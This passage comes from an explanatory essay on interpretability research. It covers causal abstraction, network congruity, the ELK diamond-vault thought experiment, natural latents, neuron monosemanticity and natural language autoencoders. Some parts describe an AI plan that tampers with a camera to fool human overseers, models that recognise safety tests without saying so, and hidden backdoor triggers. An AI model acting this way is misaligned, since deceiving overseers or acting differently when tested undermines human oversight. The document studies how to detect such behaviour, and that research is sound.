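No information is lost, but reading the first concept now requires both coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 also means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. The map that produced the misleading carry variable similarly mixes coordinates, because z₂ = s − ku combines s with u.

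But mixing doesn't destroy every abstraction. Suppose a concept is x₁ XOR x₂, and we replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃, where x₃ belongs to another block. The two copies of x₃ cancel, so the concept stays the same.

The theorem shows when two mappings are interchangeable, so some apparent conflicts between mappings aren't real. But it assumes we already have a correct abstraction and the right blocks, so we can't use it to choose between two mappings that use different blocks. It also permits changes that would make a concept unreadable. For example, a block could store sizes in scrambled order, like the variable in the section on attaching words to variables. Interventions on the whole block would still work, but a person would need the decoding table to understand it.

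### Can we compare networks without explaining them?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an explanation, without choosing what that explanation is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can examine every such network, so their method creates variants of the two networks they want to compare. It alters components outside the circuit responsible for the behaviour, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. In each of n rounds, it checks whether a variant of the first network is closer to the first network than the second network is, and does the same for a variant of the second. If s is the total number of times the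 answer is yes, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variants, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If this is true only half the time, s is n and the congruity is 1, because the activations contain no evidence that the networks work differently.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It also reflected how similar the algorithms were, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

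On sentences like the one about John and Mary, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between them. This is expected, because earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. If the result is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

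But the method requires a circuit to determine which components it may alter. For these language models, the circuits came from the same earlier studies that supplied the expected result, so the test isn't fully independent. Mahale found that the circuit reported for GPT-2 on this task depends heavily on the analyst's settings. It would be useful to know whether congruity changes with a different starting circuit.

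High congruity also doesn't show which interpretation the networks share. If researchers misinterpret the small Pythia model, they will misinterpret the large one in the same way. Researchers can use the method to find that two networks that give the same answers work differently, but not to choose between two algorithms that both fit a single network.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

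Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that it doesn't. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does this well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, but asks researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error on those questions:

L(e) = average difference between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q

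If the questions are interchange interventions and each error counts as 1, IIA is 1 − L(e). An explanation is identifiable if every other candidate has a higher error, excluding candidates that differ from it only in ways we have agreed to ignore. When several candidates tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

Choosing the simplest mapping doesn't always break the tie. Many incompatible circuits remain even among those that reproduce the behaviour with as few components as possible. Restricting the candidates to a short list can leave a single mapping, but only because the list excluded the others in advance.

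Running more tests is a better way to separate the candidate mappings. Suppose a network computes XOR twice, in separate parts A and B, and outputs 1 if either part gives 1. If we remove B, the network still answers correctly, so A looks like a complete explanation. B looks complete for the same reason if we remove A. An interchange intervention can show that neither is. If we take A's value from an input where XOR is 0 and put it into a run where XOR is 1, an explanation based on A alone predicts 0, but the output stays 1 because of B. The same intervention on B shows that B is also incomplete.

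We can predict the network's ordinary answers equally well whichever part we describe, but the choice matters if we want to change its behaviour. Someone who found only A and disabled it to stop the network from computing XOR would see no change in its answers.

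## What if the model's concepts differ from ours?

A model may divide up the world so differently from people that none of its variables matches any of our words. Finding human concepts in such a model is called ontology identification, where "ontology" means a way of dividing up the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to show why this is hard.

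### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a plan to predict what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage people would like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that tampers with the camera might produce footage that looks just as good as the footage from a plan that protects the diamond.

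To predict the footage after tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People might describe the diamond's location with one variable, whose values include "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could translate between them by finding the points that contain the diamond and matching those points to a value of the human variable. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the plan to predict what a person would conclude from them.

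| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera with a photo | An obvious photo of a diamond | No | No | Yes |
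| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers in every situation that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the loss gives no reason to expect the direct translator, not that training would produce the human simulator. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

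"Has wheels" and "is red" also couldn't be told apart when they applied to the same pictures, but a picture of a blue car separated them. Here, the example that would separate the reporters is a theft that nobody can detect, so nobody can label it. A search without labels, such as Contrast-Consistent Search, could also find the human simulator, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

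After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, so the strategy rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter might earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant difference between the worlds, so the reward alone doesn't single out the direct translator.

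### When can one agent's variable be translated into another's?

Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in the human's model to be some function of the predictor's variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that this holds under certain conditions.

Suppose Alice and Bob see two patches of a photograph of a bicycle, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every pair of patches is, but may explain the patches with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell require each person's variable, Λ, to explain everything that connects the two patches:

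P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. If the patches have only the bicycle's colour in common, colour is a mediator, because once we know the bicycle is red, we can learn nothing more about one patch from the other.

The other condition, redundancy, requires each patch to be enough on its own to determine the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Colour meets this condition too, since either patch shows it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

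Their main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. This is because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Λ. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if each value of Λ allows a single value of Λ′.

So if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob's variable might record everything in the first patch, including its scratches, but we can still read the colour from it.

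Alice gets this guarantee only if her variable is a function of each patch on its own, which is the redundancy condition. This is because Bob could use either patch as his variable, since each one trivially mediates. If Alice's variable also recorded the scratches in the first patch, nobody could recover it from a variable that recorded only the colour.

Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that the observations still share once we know Λ, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either observation. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ satisfies

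H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once we know the bias. The first batch's majority is almost redundant, since the second batch usually has the same one. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that majority.

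The majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even if we know that both batches have more heads than tails, seeing 900 heads in one makes it likely that the other has about 900. The bias is a better candidate, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly, so we have to round it. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover from either batch, but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

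### Does this apply to trained networks?

Wentworth and Lorell didn't test their conditions on a trained network, but a network that predicts accurately can meet one of them. Suppose a network reads X₁ and predicts X₂, and its later layers receive only the activations h. If the predicted probabilities are correct, h contains all the information in X₁ about X₂, so h is a mediator. Every redundant variable is then a function of h.

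The other conditions are harder to meet. Someone would have to choose two observations, show that people and the model agree on their probabilities, and show that each observation determines the human concept. The diamond example fails the last condition in the case that matters most, because footage from a hacked camera doesn't determine whether the diamond is in the vault. People and the predictor may also disagree about what will happen after a complicated plan, and the predictor is useful partly because of such disagreements.

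A small approximation error can also hide rare failures. If undetectable tampering happens in one case out of 10,000, the uncertainty about whether it has happened is about 0.0015 bits, far less than the 0.058 bits in the coin example. A reporter that always missed the tampering could therefore look almost perfect by this measure.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only guarantees that some function recovers the concept. The function may be too complicated for a probe to learn, and the network may not use the concept.

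### Do we need new words?

If no existing word fits a model's concept, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that we should treat interpretability as a communication problem. We need words to refer to machines' concepts and to teach machines precise concepts of our own. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

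To show that this is possible, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made its responses more varied. The experiments show that a new word can give people more precise control over a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments don't show whether people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a new word.

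Another possibility is that existing words are enough, but researchers have been choosing the wrong ones. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues something close to this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026. For example, he thinks the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, from the section on sets of inputs, detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is also active on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples support his description because we wouldn't have predicted them from "cats and cars".

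In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he counts each neuron's two directions of activation, or poles, separately. His preliminary estimates, reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, are that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

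A neuron's "one main job" can also be broad. One language neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata explains such cases as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for a single meaning, and that a unit can meet one but not another. For example, a neuron might have a short description but play more than one causal role. The number of meanings also depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. As *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes, a unit for cats and dogs has one meaning if we are talking about mammals and two if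 we are talking about species.

Other evidence supports part of Cammarata's argument. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied neurons in GPT-2 that detect particular word forms. About 67% of them didn't distinguish between a word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may seem to mix two concepts when it simply detects the word "bank".

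These cases show that a neuron can look strange because we have described it badly. Researchers called the InceptionV1 neuron a mixture of cats and cars even though "pointed shape" was already an ordinary phrase, so failing to find a word for a feature is weak evidence that we need a new one. But these cases don't show that every concept in a network has a short English name. Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee that we understand all of it, because it may do something different in combination with other neurons.

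### How much does a vocabulary leave out?

Instead of judging one neuron at a time, we can ask how much of a network's behaviour a whole list of concepts accounts for. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score for this purpose. Let s(x) be the strengths of the listed concepts in an input x, let R be the rest of the network after the layer we are studying, and let g be a learned function that turns the concept strengths back into activations. Using the best g we can find, the score is

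completeness = [accuracy of R(g(s(x))) − chance] / [accuracy of the network − chance]

Suppose a network classifies pictures into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, and accuracy falls to 70% when its later layers receive only what g can rebuild from the concepts. The completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the concepts account for three-quarters of the network's advantage over guessing.

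A high score doesn't mean that the concepts have the right names. If each strength is the projection of the activations onto a direction, and there are as many independent directions as neurons, g can recover the activations exactly, even if the directions are random. Leakage can also raise the score, because g can use any extra information the concept variables carry.

The score also depends on the task. If a network only has to recognise trucks, a list of concepts can be complete without including anything about the weather, even if the activations record it. To find out what the list leaves out of the activations themselves, we can measure the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

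FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Unlike completeness, FVE also counts information that later layers don't use, and it can stay high when the missing part is small but important.

### Describing activations in sentences

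A fixed list of concepts can omit something that a sentence could express by combining ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains models to write such sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study. The verbalizer, V, turns activations into a short text, and the reconstructor, A, turns that text back into activations. V and A play the same roles as the abstraction and concretization functions in the section on step-by-step translation.

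The two parts train together to minimise the average of

‖h − A(V(h))‖²

Training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, so the researchers first trained them on summaries that Claude wrote of the text the model had read. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. English descriptions of under 500 tokens can therefore preserve most of the variance in the activations, although part of the missing 20–40% may reflect imperfect training rather than the limits of English.

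The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies to show that the mapping into language has compositional structure. It also found that an autoencoder trained for one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model with little loss in fraction of variance explained (FVE).

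### Can a false description rebuild the right activations?

A description can allow perfect reconstruction without being true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" whenever the activations represent a dog, and "dog" whenever they represent a cat. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it will still rebuild the right activations. More generally, let π be any reversible change to the descriptions. If we replace V with π∘V and A with A∘π⁻¹, the reconstruction becomes

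A(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = A(V(h))

so the error stays the same. Only the initial summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from their style, give training a reason to use words in their ordinary sense.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish between identifying a state and describing it. A sentence can contain enough information to pick out one set of activations and still be wrong about what those activations do.

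Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE much, so the information doesn't depend mainly on exact wording. But if the descriptions consistently swapped cats and dogs, the swap could go undetected in all three tests, because a paraphrase or translation would preserve it.

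An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the problem also arises in practice. The experiment used two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had tried to make false.

| Initial summaries | FVE before reconstruction training | FVE after | Accurate claims before | Accurate claims after |
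|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, but nearly all its claims about the text were false. Training for reconstruction also made the first autoencoder's claims less accurate.

The descriptions were still partly related to the text. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which described the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true details may therefore carry most of the information the reconstructor needs. The false claims could also contain information if they vary between texts in ways the reconstructor can learn.

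The experiment used one small model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, but its accuracy varied with the kind of claim. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about names and other entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder trained on false summaries, so FVE is a poor guide to which descriptions to trust.

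Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They also found that claims appearing in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion by another method. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) also scores usefulness, false claims and writing quality separately, instead of relying on reconstruction.

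### Do the descriptions predict what the model will do?

One can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the scaled-up difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme ending in "mouse" or "house".

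The edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added steering vector might work like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the original activations encoded a belief. The vector also comes entirely from the reconstructor. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into activations with the right effect, but not that the verbalizer's original description was accurate.

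The same ambiguity affects a more important use of the method, which is finding out whether a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced these signs. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations only reflected that a prompt looks artificial.

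A stricter check would use a description to predict activations on texts that weren't used to write it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a related score when training models to describe features. A separate language model reads a description and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each part of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Swapping "cat" and "dog" would lower this score if the separate model uses the words normally. But the score can't distinguish a feature's meaning from something that always accompanies that meaning in the test texts.

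None of these checks can make a describer express a concept it has no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) avoids descriptions and instead trains a model to write example texts that produce activations along a chosen direction. People then have to work out what the examples have in common, which can be hard even when the answer is as simple as a pointed shape.
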